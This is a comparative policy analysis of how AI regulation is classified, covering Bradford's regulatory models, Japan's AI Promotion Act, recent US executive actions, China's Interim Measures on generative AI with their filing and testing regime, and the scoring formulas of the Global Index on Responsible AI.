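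The typology of development, control and promotion is slightly weighted towards promotion. Five of its 13 functions belong to promotion and four to each of the other themes, so a strategy that mentioned all 13 would score 38% for promotion and 31% each for development and control. Developing human capital, which all 31 strategies mention, counts towards promotion. "Control" includes data policy, much of which consists of making more data available to developers. Small differences can also decide a country's type. When the researchers coded Lithuania's strategy by hand, control and promotion tied at 40% each. Averaging these scores with the topic model's results gave 34.5% for control and 37.5% for promotion, so Lithuania was classified as a "promotion" country by a margin of three percentage points.

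### Does the type predict any rule?

The EU's AI Act provides a simple test of the strategy-based types. Fifteen of the 22 countries in Djeffal and colleagues' sample are EU members. They include matches for all four types, yet the same Act applies to all of them, so knowing a member's type in 2020 would not have helped to predict the main AI law its companies now face. The EU's own strategy barely matched the regulatory type, at 0.51, and 12 countries scored higher. In the other typology, "promotion" countries were expected to have fewer protective rules, but that group includes Ireland and Lithuania, where the Act also applies.

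The failure is understandable, because a strategy is a statement of plans, and a government can later change its mind or have to apply an EU law. A fairer test would be whether the type predicts something in the strategy itself. Djeffal and colleagues tested this for public responsibility, meaning measures to safeguard rights, involve the people affected by AI or direct the technology towards social goals. They expected market-oriented states to leave such matters aside. About 22% of all measures concerned public responsibility, but the share in each strategy was only weakly related to the country's type. Entrepreneurial and regulatory states did have more such measures in absolute terms, perhaps only because their strategies contained more measures of every kind.

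Bradford's labels can mislead readers about how a law works. She calls the EU's approach rights-driven, but as Huq describes it, the EU's AI Act sorts AI by degree of risk and attaches duties to each level, rather than starting from a list of rights. In the United States, the White House's non-binding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022) did start from rights, while Colorado's 2024 law, one of the first comprehensive state AI laws, has a design similar to the EU's. These examples don't contradict Bradford, because her labels concern what governments are trying to protect, and that aim doesn't determine a law's structure.

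### Japan: a statute without penalties

Japan belongs with South Korea among "countries with a national AI statute", but not among "countries whose AI statute penalises companies", because its AI Promotion Act has no penalties for private companies.

It is harder to decide whether the Act is binding. One coder might treat bad publicity as a legal consequence for a company that ignores official guidance, while another might count only fines and orders. Both answers are defensible unless the codebook specifies which consequences count. Counting only fines and orders would still not show that companies in Japan can do as they like with AI, because rules specific to AI often operate alongside general law and sectoral regulation, as Prabhakar and colleagues point out.

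Japan's score profile from 2020 was a rather better guide to its later legislation than a yes-or-no category. Its strategy resembled that of an entrepreneurial state (0.79) and a self-regulation-promoting state (0.62), but not a regulatory one (0.30). Five years later, the legislature passed a law that promotes AI and relies on cooperation from companies. Although this is only one case, and the EU's profile gave little hint of the AI Act, four scores do retain more information than a single label.

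Another way to preserve it is to avoid types altogether. CEIMIA's *A Comparative Framework for AI Regulatory Policy* (2023), from a centre of expertise in Montreal, compares Canada, China, the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States on seven features:

- the definition of AI
- key aims
- scope
- approach to risk
- regulatory requirements
- monitoring and enforcement
- flexibility

Such a grid would list Japan's statute under requirements and its lack of penalties under enforcement, so nobody would need to decide whether Japan "really" regulates AI. But a grid is much harder to remember than a label.

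### The United States: a market-driven country?

Bradford applied the label "market-driven" to the United States while Joe Biden was president, and it appears to fit US policy under Donald Trump too. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety, and a new order called for a plan to strengthen American leadership and remove barriers to AI development. In March 2026 the administration asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws, according to BISI's *US AI Framework and the Politics of Deregulation*.

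But the label had also covered a government that was directing its agencies to act on AI safety and civil rights, so it may still fit only because it is broad. Bradford's 2023 essay *After the Fall of the American Digital Empire*, drawn from the book, argued that the United States was turning against its own model, and cited a survey in which 72% of American adults thought social media companies had too much political power. Federal policy then moved in the opposite direction, at least until mid-2026.

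Djeffal and colleagues are cautious about their classification of the United States as market-oriented. The American strategy they used predates Biden's presidency, and they warn that it may reflect how the government sees itself more than what it does.

The states' binding rules are the first complication for the "market-driven" label. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) cites the recent example of Illinois to show that American regulation is more complex than people generally acknowledge. The state's governor signed an Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, only months after the White House had asked Congress to override such laws. The label fits what the White House wanted in March better than the law in Illinois.

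The federal government also intervened directly in June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that on 12 June the government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Because the company could not sort its users by nationality in real time, it disabled both models for everyone. According to Lawfare, the order was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of the chips that train it. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) reports that the order lasted 18 days.

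This doesn't strictly refute the label "market-driven", because the government cited national security, which Bradford's model explicitly allows as a reason to intervene. Nor was it the first such case. In 2024, Congress ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban. But the exception is now large enough to matter. By Anthropic's account, the government recalled a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people over a narrow way of getting around its safeguards. If national security can justify that, the label is little help in predicting what will happen to the most capable models.

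Rules on releasing new models are also hard to classify. Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework for such models. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points to a clause stating that nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". On paper, the United States has no licensing system. But the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August without publishing it, and Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary in name only. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, also describes a licensing system in practice and lists basic points that remain unclear, including which models the framework covers and who has access to it.

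A coder would enter "voluntary" based on the executive order, but might enter "licensing" based on the apparent effect. Conner's description seems plausible, since the June directive had shown that the government could take a model off the market in a single evening. After that, a company may not feel free to refuse a voluntary request. But the framework isn't public, so its terms can't be coded. The best entry is "unknown", with a date, along with a separate entry for the export controls that the government used.

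Analysts disagree about whether the events of June were a change. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, argues that the administration keeps changing its AI strategy, and points out that it had been promoting exports of American AI before it barred foreigners from the two models. According to Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, the June executive order continued the administration's usual way of governing, which relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary procedures. Both could be right, because a government with wide discretion can change its policy quickly. In that case, the most stable feature of American AI governance under Trump is the executive's freedom to act, which the label "market-driven" does not capture.

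### When a simple type is good enough

Scholars who know these problems still use Bradford's types. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* calls them "a useful starting point" for comparing AI regulation, though it also reports Wenlong Li's objection that such typologies miss each regime's internal complexity and changes over time.

Some evidence supports this more modest use. In June 2026, two members of Congress, one from each party, circulated a draft Great American AI Act that would create a comprehensive safety regime for AI. Someone who took "market-driven" to mean "unregulated" would not have expected it. But the same article by Dunne, published by the GW Regulatory Studies Center, describes the draft as classic American product-safety legislation, which attempts to correct market failures rather than proclaim rights. That is close to what one would expect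 from Bradford's account. The label was therefore a better guide to how American legislators would justify strict rules than to whether they would propose them.

A simple type is therefore reasonable for a first reading of a government's broad aims or likely arguments, especially if the type was designed for that country. Huq criticises *Digital Empires* for focusing on the great powers and ignoring the regulatory efforts of smaller ones or treating them as derivative. Japan has no obvious place among the three models, and calling it "market-driven" because its AI statute has no penalties would overlook how strongly its strategy resembled that of an entrepreneurial state.

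Bradford's labels are probably an adequate starting point for a journalist explaining why the United States and the European Union disagree over technology rules. But a company that wants to release a model in Illinois or Tokyo has to read the rules there to learn its duties and the consequences of breaching them.

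## China's generative AI rules and how they were classified

Scholars have called China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services a tool of content control, a signal of support for industry, an act of political caution, and the joint work of officials and companies. The Measures have only 24 articles, so a reader can quickly check these descriptions against the text. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, published a draft on 11 April 2023, and the final rules took effect on 15 August. The two versions differ a good deal, so the check requires both. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, translated the draft and included the Chinese original. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*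 (2023), an entry in a tracker of AI laws and policies, reproduces an English translation of the final text.

### Where the Measures rank

National legislation in China has three main levels. The National People's Congress and its Standing Committee pass statutes, the State Council (the cabinet) issues administrative regulations, and ministries and similar bodies issue departmental rules, which may not contradict the other two. The Interim Measures are departmental rules. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview of Chinese AI regulation for companies, places such rules under three statutes: the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law.

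Seven bodies, led by the CAC, issued the Measures. The others were the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency), the broadcasting regulator, and the ministries of education, science and technology, industry and information technology, and public security.

The title of the Interim Measures does not indicate their legal rank. China's Internet Information Services Measures use the same Chinese word for "Measures", and CCTV News' *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026) correctly calls those an administrative regulation. Writers in English often call the Interim Measures an administrative regulation too, which puts them one level too high.

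The Measures are binding despite their low legal rank, and a company that breaches them can lose the right to offer its service. Their rank limits the penalties they can create, because under Chinese law only a statute or an administrative regulation can introduce the heavier ones. It also let the CAC and its partners go from draft to final text in three months, while a statute can take years.

### From the draft to the final text

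The CAC took comments on the draft until 10 May 2023. These are the clauses that changed most:

| Subject | April 2023 draft | Interim Measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of output | Content "shall be true and accurate" (Art. 4) | Provider takes effective measures to increase accuracy and reliability, given the type of service (Art. 4) |
| Training data | Provider can ensure that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse (Art. 7) | Provider takes effective measures to increase these qualities (Art. 7) |
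| Bad output | Provider filters it and prevents a repeat within three months, by retraining or similar means (Art. 15) | Provider promptly stops or removes it, corrects the model and reports to the authorities; no deadline for retraining (Art. 14) |
| Security assessment | Every service for the public, before launch (Art. 6) | Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people (Art. 17) |
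| Fine | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where statutes and regulations are silent (Art. 20) | None of its own (Art. 21) |
| Overreliance and addiction | Provider protects all users (Art. 10) | Provider protects minors (Art. 10) |
| User profiles | Ban on profiling users from what they type and how they use the service (Art. 11) | No such ban, but a ban on collecting unnecessary personal information (Art. 11) |
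| Real names | Users must give their real identity (Art. 9) | No such clause |

The first two changes replace a duty to achieve a result with a duty to make an effort. Under the draft, a provider broke the rules whenever its model stated a falsehood, a standard no language model in 2023 could meet. Under the final text, it breaks the accuracy rule only if it fails to take effective measures. A reader could easily miss this large concession in a summary that only listed "accuracy" as a topic of both documents.

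In some respects, though, the final text is stricter than the draft. Article 14 adds duties for providers to tell the authorities about bad output and to report users who break the law. The final text still bans false information and adds a ban on content that harms the nation's image, but it drops the draft's vague reference to content that "may upset economic order or social order".

Dropping the fine mattered less than it may seem. Both versions refer regulators first to the penalties in existing statutes, and the draft's fine of about $1,400 to $14,000 applied only where no statute or regulation did. In those cases, regulators can now give a warning, criticise the company publicly or order a correction. If the company refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend the service, which would cost a large provider far more than the maximum fine of 100,000 yuan.

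The seven bodies also added several clauses that favour the industry. Article 3 gives development and security equal weight and provides for "tolerant and cautious" regulation. Articles 5 and 6 encourage innovation, shared computing resources and public training data. These clauses give companies no enforceable rights, but they show officials how the government wants them to use their discretion.

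### Whom the rules cover

Article 2 applies the Measures to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. The Measures therefore don't cover a bank whose staff draft letters with an in-house chatbot, or a laboratory that trains a model and never releases it. They also apply to foreign chatbots that serve the mainland public, and under Article 20 the CAC can ask other agencies to block any that don't comply.

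The final text's exemption for research and internal use may have settled a doubt about the draft's scope more than it narrowed the rules. Many accounts describe it as another concession because they take the draft to have covered those activities, but the evidence for that is weaker than it looks. In the translation by Huang and colleagues, the draft applies to the development and use of generative AI products "and to the provision of services to the public", which sounds like two separate things. The Chinese sentence has no such "and", and can be read as covering only those who develop or use generative AI products to serve the public. *China Proposes Draft Measures to Regulate Generative AI* (2023), on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, follows this reading and describes the draft as regulating services "provided to the public in mainland China".

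Article 22 counts companies that supply generative AI through a programming interface (API) as providers, but it is unclear how the rules apply when their only customers are other businesses. If one of those businesses builds a public chatbot on the interface, at least one of the two companies must be providing a service to the public. The text doesn't specify which company has which duties, though the CAC has partly settled this through its filing practice.

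### The security assessment and the filing, step by step

Article 17 requires three steps:

1. The provider decides whether its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Measures don't define this phrase. It comes from the CAC's 2018 provisions on security assessments, which cover forums, chat groups, short video, livestreaming and any other service through which people can voice opinions or organise.
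2. If the service qualifies, the provider carries out a security assessment under "relevant state provisions".
3. It files its algorithm under China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. The filing states the kind of service, where the company uses the algorithm, the type of algorithm and the results of a self-assessment. The provider has to update the filing when these details change.

The CAC then added steps of its own, which Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November, sets out:

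4. The provider goes to its local cyberspace office to file the generative AI service itself, in addition to the algorithm. The CAC completes the filing at national level and publishes it.
5. If a product only calls on a model that another company has already filed, for example through an API, the local office registers the product instead.
6. Once the product is live, it must show the name of the model and the filing or registration number in a prominent place or on its details page.

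The notice cites the Measures as the basis for all this, but Article 17 mentions only a security assessment and an algorithm filing. Someone who read only the Measures would miss the procedure that decides in practice whether a chatbot can launch.

The draft required the assessment and filing before launch, whereas the final text sets no time for them. The 2022 algorithm rules allow ten working days *after* a service starts. In practice, providers of major public chatbots wait for the CAC's approval before launching, so the system works much like a licence, even though "filing" suggests that a company only hands in documents. A coder could reasonably enter "notification" based on the text or "approval" based on the practice, and a good codebook would let coders record both.

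Even careful summaries can be imprecise on these points. The Library of Congress (2023) compared the draft and final versions and correctly noted that the final one limits the assessment to services that can influence or mobilise the public. But it also wrote that providers must "apply to the CAC" for the assessment, which is close to the draft's wording. The final text has providers carry out the assessment under other state provisions.

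### What the tests measure

The Measures set no pass mark. The details are in a technical document, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published on 29 February 2024. It isn't law, but providers use it for their security assessments and regulators refer to it when reviewing those assessments. A recommended national standard on the same subject followed in November 2025.

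The 2024 document lists 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of personal rights. The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering these risks and draws at least 1,000 at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it ought to answer. The second sample includes questions about China's political system and history.

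The limit on refusals matters for classification because it suggests that regulators care about more than suppressing content. A model that refused every question touching on politics would fail this test. However, each provider writes its own question bank and marks its own answers, so a pass depends heavily on how hard the questions are, and 90% results from different companies are not comparable.

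### How many services have completed the process

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the national filing and local offices had registered another 955 applications or functions. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the totals for the end of 2025 and the additions during that year, from which one can work out the totals for 2024:

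| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Registrations are growing fastest. Local offices added 68 in May and June 2026, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and 224 in September and October. The growth fits a market in which many companies build products on a smaller number of models.

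These figures count products that completed the filing process. They don't show how many providers applied, how many failed or gave up, or how long they waited, so nobody can calculate a refusal rate from them. They also aren't a count of Chinese AI models, because one company can file several services and internal models need no filing.

### Enforcement and the courts

The CAC's best-publicised enforcement comes in campaigns. In July 2026 it announced results from the first phase of a campaign against abuses of AI applications. According to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree, the authorities dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information. Only 1,586 services and applications had completed a filing or registration by the end of June, so most of those 14,000 products can't have been through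 the process.

This is good evidence that regulators act, but weaker evidence of how strictly they apply the Measures. "Dealt with" could mean anything from a warning to removal from app stores, and a campaign like this can draw on several sets of rules. The campaign also suggests that many products reached the public without a filing. The system seems strict for large companies, which can't easily avoid notice, and much looser for small ones until a campaign begins.

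The Measures deal with what providers owe the state and contain no rules on damages for people whom a service harms. But in February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court relied on them in a copyright case. The licence holder for Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, had sued a company whose website generated pictures of the character. The court used duties in the Measures to decide whether the company had taken reasonable care. It found that the site had no proper channel for complaints, gave users no warning about infringement and did not label its images, and it ordered the company to pay 10,000 yuan. The sum was small and the ruling doesn't bind other courts, but the case shows that a private party can benefit from the Measures, which a coder who looked only at the penalties in Article 21 would not expect.

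### Four common misreadings

Some descriptions of China's generative AI law mistakenly cite provisions from the draft Measures, such as the requirement that AI output be true and accurate, the three-month deadline for retraining a model, and fines of up to 100,000 yuan. Trackers can encourage this mistake. AGORA's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) lists the draft as a proposal that is "not yet enacted", based on a copy from October 2024, more than a year after the final version took effect. A researcher who counted entries by status would therefore count one enacted Chinese law on generative AI and one pending. AGORA's entry for the final version also gives a proposal date of July 2024 for rules enacted in July 2023. The final version can be identified by the word "Interim" in its title and its 24 articles, compared with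 21 in the draft.

The Measures apply only to systems that generate content for the public, so they don't cover facial recognition, credit scoring or self-driving cars unless such a system also does this. Another tracker's entry, Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), lists the CAC's notices under the economic activity "ML and AI development". The label is understandable, since most of the companies that file are AI developers. But a user who filtered by that activity could easily conclude that China makes companies register the models they develop, when the duty depends on offering a service to the public.

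Classifying the Measures as a general AI law misstates both their scope and their legal rank. They leave news, film and artistic creation to other rules where these exist (Article 2), and direct each ministry to write rules for its own field (Article 16). The law firm HSF Kramer says that China has no unified AI regulation like the EU's AI Act.

The list of banned content in Article 4 is long and severe, but strict wording doesn't show how often regulators impose penalties. The lack of a fine in the Measures doesn't show that they are weak either, because a company that fails the filing can't lawfully launch its chatbot and so loses the whole market. Assessing enforcement requires separate evidence, such as published penalties, how long filings take and the reasons for refusals.

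### Newer rules, and still no AI law

A classification of China that rests on the Interim Measures alone is out of date. The government has added several instruments since 2023, most of them for particular uses of AI:

| Date | Instrument | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| In force 1 September 2025 | Measures for labelling AI-generated content | Visible labels and hidden markers |
| In force 1 January 2026 | Amendment to the Cybersecurity Law | A general clause on AI in a statute |
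| Issued 20 March 2026 | AI ethics review measures | Ethics review of AI work |
| Draft of 3 April 2026 | Measures on digital virtual avatars | Duties for avatar services, including protection of personal information |
| In force 15 July 2026 | Interim Measures on anthropomorphic AI interaction services | Safety assessments and protection against emotional dependence |
| Draft of 3 July 2026 | Revised Internet Information Services Measures | A section on AI services in an administrative regulation |

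The labelling rules replaced a short reference in Article 12 of the Interim Measures with a full system. A mandatory standard specifies how to label text, images, audio and video, and some duties apply to platforms that spread the content as well as to the companies that generate it.

The amendment to the Cybersecurity Law has a higher legal rank but less detail. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* describes the new clause as committing the government to improve ethical norms and strengthen risk monitoring and safety oversight. The clause is addressed to the state, so by itself it places no obligations on companies. The amendment also raised the law's maximum fines. Article 21 of the Interim Measures refers regulators to that law for penalties, so some breaches of the Measures now carry higher maximum fines, although the Measures themselves did not change.

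The rules on anthropomorphic services cover AI companions and similar products. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they apply to services that imitate a human personality and provide ongoing emotional interaction, which excludes ordinary customer service bots. A provider must submit a safety assessment to the provincial cyberspace office before launch, and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Article 17 of the Interim Measures lacks such clear thresholds and explicit timing. Zhao argues in *China's new AI rules* that the earlier rules concentrated on content, algorithms and data, and that new ones on ethics, AI agents and companions fill gaps they left.

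The draft revision of the Internet Information Services Measures has 94 articles and covers labelling, recommendation algorithms and responses to serious AI safety risks, according to Yicai's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026). If the State Council adopts it, duties that now exist mainly in departmental rules will have a legal basis one level higher, which could change the ranking of the whole system. Comments closed on 2 August 2026.

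China still has no national law specifically on AI, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The State Council put a general AI law on its legislative plan in June 2023, and officials have promised progress several times since. Caixin reports that on 3 November 2026 an official of the planning agency said the government would speed up "foundational and comprehensive" AI legislation. The Standing Committee ended its session three days later. It ratified an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, but Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) mentions no AI law among those passed. Meanwhile, the cities of Hangzhou and Xiamen published their own draft regulations in July 2026 to promote their AI industries.

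### Does "state-driven" describe these rules?

Bradford's "state-driven" model, which combines technological ambition with control over speech, fits both the April draft and the final text, although a company would find them very different to comply with. The label is therefore accurate but not much use here, because a reader can't tell from it which version became law.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, considers information control a central goal of China's AI rules, though not the only one. The text of the rules supports this view. The duty to file depends on whether a service can influence opinion or mobilise people, not on whether it could, for example, give dangerous medical advice. The seven bodies weakened many clauses of the draft, but they kept almost all of the political part of the list of banned content and added to it.

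The legal scholar Angela Zhang argues that the Measures offer the public little protection and mainly signal to the industry that the government wants it to grow. Much of the revision supports this view. It removed the ban on profiling users and the protection against overreliance for adults. Her claim about protection goes a bit far as a description of the text, because the Measures still forbid discrimination, limit the collection of personal data and require a channel for complaints. But statutes already imposed several of these duties, so the Measures added less for users than their length suggests.

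Content control and support for industry are compatible aims. Content control explains most of what survived the revision, and support for industry explains most of what didn't. Some clauses fit both aims equally well. The best example is Article 2's exemption for research and internal use, which isn't evidence for either reading over the other, because a government would exempt a bank's in-house chatbot whether it wanted to help industry or cared only about public speech.

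A note in the *Harvard Journal of Law and Technology* emphasizes political caution instead. Caution would help explain why the rules are "interim" and why so much depends on later decisions by officials, who can tighten or relax the system without rewriting it. But caution predicts very little, because both a strict rule and a delay in making one can count as cautious.

Other scholars question whether the state alone drives the rules. Cheng and Lim (2025), and Chen and Xu in *Computer Law and Security Review*, describe rules that the state and private companies shape together, much as Wu treats Chinese technology companies as co-regulators. The changes between April and July look like a success for companies, which had a month to comment on the draft, but they may instead have come from bargaining within the state. The CAC published the draft, while seven bodies, including the planning agency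 and the ministries responsible for science and industry, issued the final text. Those bodies have their own reasons to want a strong AI sector and could have insisted on the same changes without any company comments. If that is what happened, "state-driven" is a better label than its critics allow.

Better evidence could separate these readings:

- **Comments and intermediate drafts.** If companies asked for particular changes and the wording of the final text follows theirs, they probably had real influence. If the changes first appear in comments from other ministries, the bargaining explanation is more likely.
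- **Reasons for failed filings.** Failures that mostly concern political content would support content control. Failures that mostly concern privacy or discrimination would count against the claim that the system does little for the public.
- **Penalties by type of breach.** Campaign totals such as 14,000 products are no help without a breakdown.
- **Cases where the aims conflict.** Suppose that a leading Chinese model repeatedly produces banned political content, and that suspending it would badly hurt the company. Whether regulators suspend it would reveal more about their priorities than any number of cases in which safety and growth happen to agree.

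The first two would require documents that the CAC doesn't publish, but the rules on AI companions provide some public evidence. They impose new costs on a growing industry to protect minors and elderly people from emotional dependence, which is hard to explain as either support for companies or control of political speech. Zhang's description may fit the 2023 rules better than the 2026 ones.

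## Turning legal texts into scores

A scholar can write that China's generative AI rules serve both content control and industrial growth, but a researcher coding the same rules for an index has to pick one answer in each field, such as horizontal or vertical, binding or non-binding, yes or no. Adams and colleagues published the formulas behind GIRAI's 17 AI policy indicators, so readers can see how much scores depend on these choices. Each indicator covers one topic, such as children's rights or impact assessments.

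*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) has a researcher first select up to two "frameworks" for each country and indicator. A framework is a law, regulation, policy, strategy or guideline from the national or federal government that deals with AI's effects on the indicator's topic. It need not be an AI law. The index counts Ethiopia's 2024 data protection law, for example, which requires employers to tell staff about automated decisions. For online abuse of women, the index accepted general laws only with evidence that somebody had applied them to AI. Two countries with the same criminal code could therefore get different scores because only one has had a deepfake case.

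The researcher also records up to three government initiatives for each framework, such as a training programme or an oversight body. A country with no framework can still get credit for initiatives.

### How GIRAI scores a framework

A framework can earn up to 16 points:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Type of document | 10 to 12 for a law, policy, strategy or white paper; 7 for a guideline; 1 for a draft |
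| Scope | 1 if horizontal, 0 if vertical |
| Consultation | 1 if the government consulted stakeholders |
| Operational provisions | Up to 1, for an implementing body, a plan, a budget, and monitoring and evaluation (for laws, only the body and the monitoring count) |
| Thematic coverage | Up to 1, averaged over three or four elements of the topic |

A binding text gets one point more than a non-binding text of the same type. Guidelines and drafts can't earn the points for consultation or operational provisions because researchers don't collect that information for them.

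The calculation then continues as follows:

1. If the framework exempts defence and security, multiply its points by 0.9.
2. If there are two frameworks, take their average. If there is only one and it covers only state bodies or only private actors, halve it. (A few indicators have their own version of this rule. The one on public procurement has no halving, since it concerns only the state.)
3. Add 2 points per initiative, up to 6. If there are two frameworks, count only the initiatives of the one that has more.
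4. Rescale the result to run from 0 to 100:

indicator score = 100 × (framework points + initiative points) / 22

The first edition mostly recorded whether a framework existed and how enforceable that type of framework was. Adams and colleagues added the other items to show in more detail what frameworks contain and how likely governments are to implement them. But the type of document still accounts for 12 of the 16 points, while thematic coverage, the only item about how the text covers the topic, accounts for one. A law that covers children's rights in full therefore scores at most one point more than an otherwise identical law that barely mentions them.

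### What earns points

The following scores come from applying the published formulas to invented cases. The assumptions are that a binding law earns 12 points and that every item the description leaves open earns full marks.

| Case | Calculation | Framework points |
|---|---|---|
| Binding horizontal law for state and private actors | 12 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 16 |
| The same law with a defence exemption | 16 × 0.9 | 14.4 |
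| Binding sectoral law for private firms only | (12 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 1) × 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Voluntary horizontal guideline for state and private actors | 7 + 1 + 1 | 9 |
| The law worth 16, with the guideline beside it | (16 + 9) / 2 | 12.5 |
| The sectoral law, with the guideline beside it | (15 + 9) / 2 | 12 |

The voluntary guideline scores higher than the binding sectoral law because the formula halves the score of a law that does not cover the state, while being binding adds only one point. There is a case for giving weight to reach, since governments both regulate AI and use it, as Adams and colleagues stress, and a law that restrains companies but not the police leaves a large gap. Still, few readers would guess that reach can matter seven times as much as legal force, particularly as the methodology's summary states that binding frameworks get higher scores.

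Averaging can also lower a country's score when it has both a law and a guideline on the same topic. A country with a law worth 16 points loses 3.5 of them if the researcher also records a guideline. This lowers the indicator by almost 16 points on the 0–100 scale. Adams and colleagues give both frameworks equal weight because they assume that the two complement each other. But if a guideline complements a law, adding it should never lower the score. Using the higher of the two scores or scoring both texts together as one body of rules would avoid the problem.

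The same guideline raises the score of the country with the sectoral law from 7.5 to 12, because the halving applies only to single frameworks. Presumably this is because a second framework may cover whoever the first leaves out, but the score doesn't depend on whether it does. Two sectoral laws that both cover only private firms would keep all 15 points, although neither would bind the state.

Initiatives also count for more than one might expect. One initiative earns 2 points, twice as much as making a text binding, and a training workshop earns as much as an independent oversight body. Adams and colleagues found training courses and workshops in 70 countries and independent oversight bodies in only 28. They write that activities such as these courses and workshops are "not substitutes for durable governance institutions", but their formula scores them as if they were. A country with three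 workshops and no framework would get 6 points, or 27 out of 100.

For voluntary documents, the label can affect the score more than anything else. A non-binding policy can earn at least 14 points, and a guideline no more than 9. Policies are not always easy to distinguish from guidelines, nor strategies from regulations. Brazil's AI strategy, for example, is also a ministerial ordinance. Whether Japan's AI Promotion Act is binding is a difficult question, but the answer changes each indicator by only one point out of 22.

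The indicator scores are therefore a poor basis for claims about enforceable law, and the codes behind them are a much better one. Adams and colleagues seem to agree, because they built most of their report on simple counts and explain that scores involve decisions whose meaning may not be clear to everyone. Their finding that most frameworks in the Global South are non-binding uses only the binding/non-binding field, so the problems with averaging and halving don't affect it.

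### Scoring the Interim Measures

China's Interim Measures show how far two careful coders could differ. The table applies the scheme to GIRAI's safety and security indicator and compares the lowest and highest codes that seem defensible. Its scores are calculated from the formulas and are not GIRAI's own entry for China.

| Field | Lowest | Highest | What the coder has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
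| Type | 12 | 12 | Little: these are binding rules issued by ministries |
| Scope | 0 | 1 | Whether rules for one kind of system, used in every sector, are vertical or horizontal |
| Consultation | 1 | 1 | Little: the CAC took public comments on the draft |
| Operational provisions | 0.5 | 1 | Whether inspecting providers counts as monitoring and evaluation |
| Coverage | 0.5 | 1 | How fully the Measures deal with safety |
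| Subtotal | 14 | 16 | |
| Defence exemption | × 0.9 | none | Whether leaving out systems that nobody offers to the public amounts to an exemption |
| Reach | × 0.5 | × 1 | Whether the Measures cover state bodies as well as companies |
| Framework points | 6.3 | 16 | |

Before initiatives are counted, the indicator score could range from 29 to 73 out of 100. Neither extreme is likely, since a coder would have to make every doubtful choice in the same direction. The low answer on defence is especially weak because the Measures contain no clause about the military.

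Reach is hard to code, and this choice alone can reduce a score from 14 points to 7. The wording of the Measures favours "both", since a ministry with a public chatbot has the same duties as a company. But the Measures exempt internal use, and most of the providers that file are companies, so a coder could reasonably enter "non-state only".

Suppose the coder also records the security requirements that the standards committee TC260 published in February 2024. That document scores 8 points as a vertical guideline with full coverage. If the Measures scored 14 before any halving, the average is 11, whichever answer the coder gave on reach, because the halving no longer applies. Adding the second document would therefore lower one coder's score from 14 to 11 and raise the other's from 7 to 11, so the scores would no longer show their disagreement. Coders must also decide whether a technical document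 from a standards committee counts as a government guideline.

The Interim Measures were not too old to be counted in the 2026 edition. Researchers collected data for that edition from 1 November 2023 to 30 September 2025, but they also counted older texts still in use, such as Canada's 2019 directive on automated decisions. The Measures also fell within the period covered by the first edition. LIRNEasia, a Sri Lankan research organisation that worked on the index, gives that period as 1 November 2021 to 1 November 2023 on its page *The Global Index on Responsible AI* (2024).

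This makes one of the 2026 results puzzling. Adams and colleagues list China among about 30 countries that gained a framework on safety and security between the two editions. Yet the Measures had been in force for over two months when the first period ended, and they required providers to improve the accuracy and reliability of their services. The first edition's indicator was called "Safety, Accuracy and Reliability". Perhaps the first team missed the Measures or decided they were about something else. In either case, some of China's apparent progress would reflect a change in coding, though China also issued further rules and standards on AI safety between the editions.

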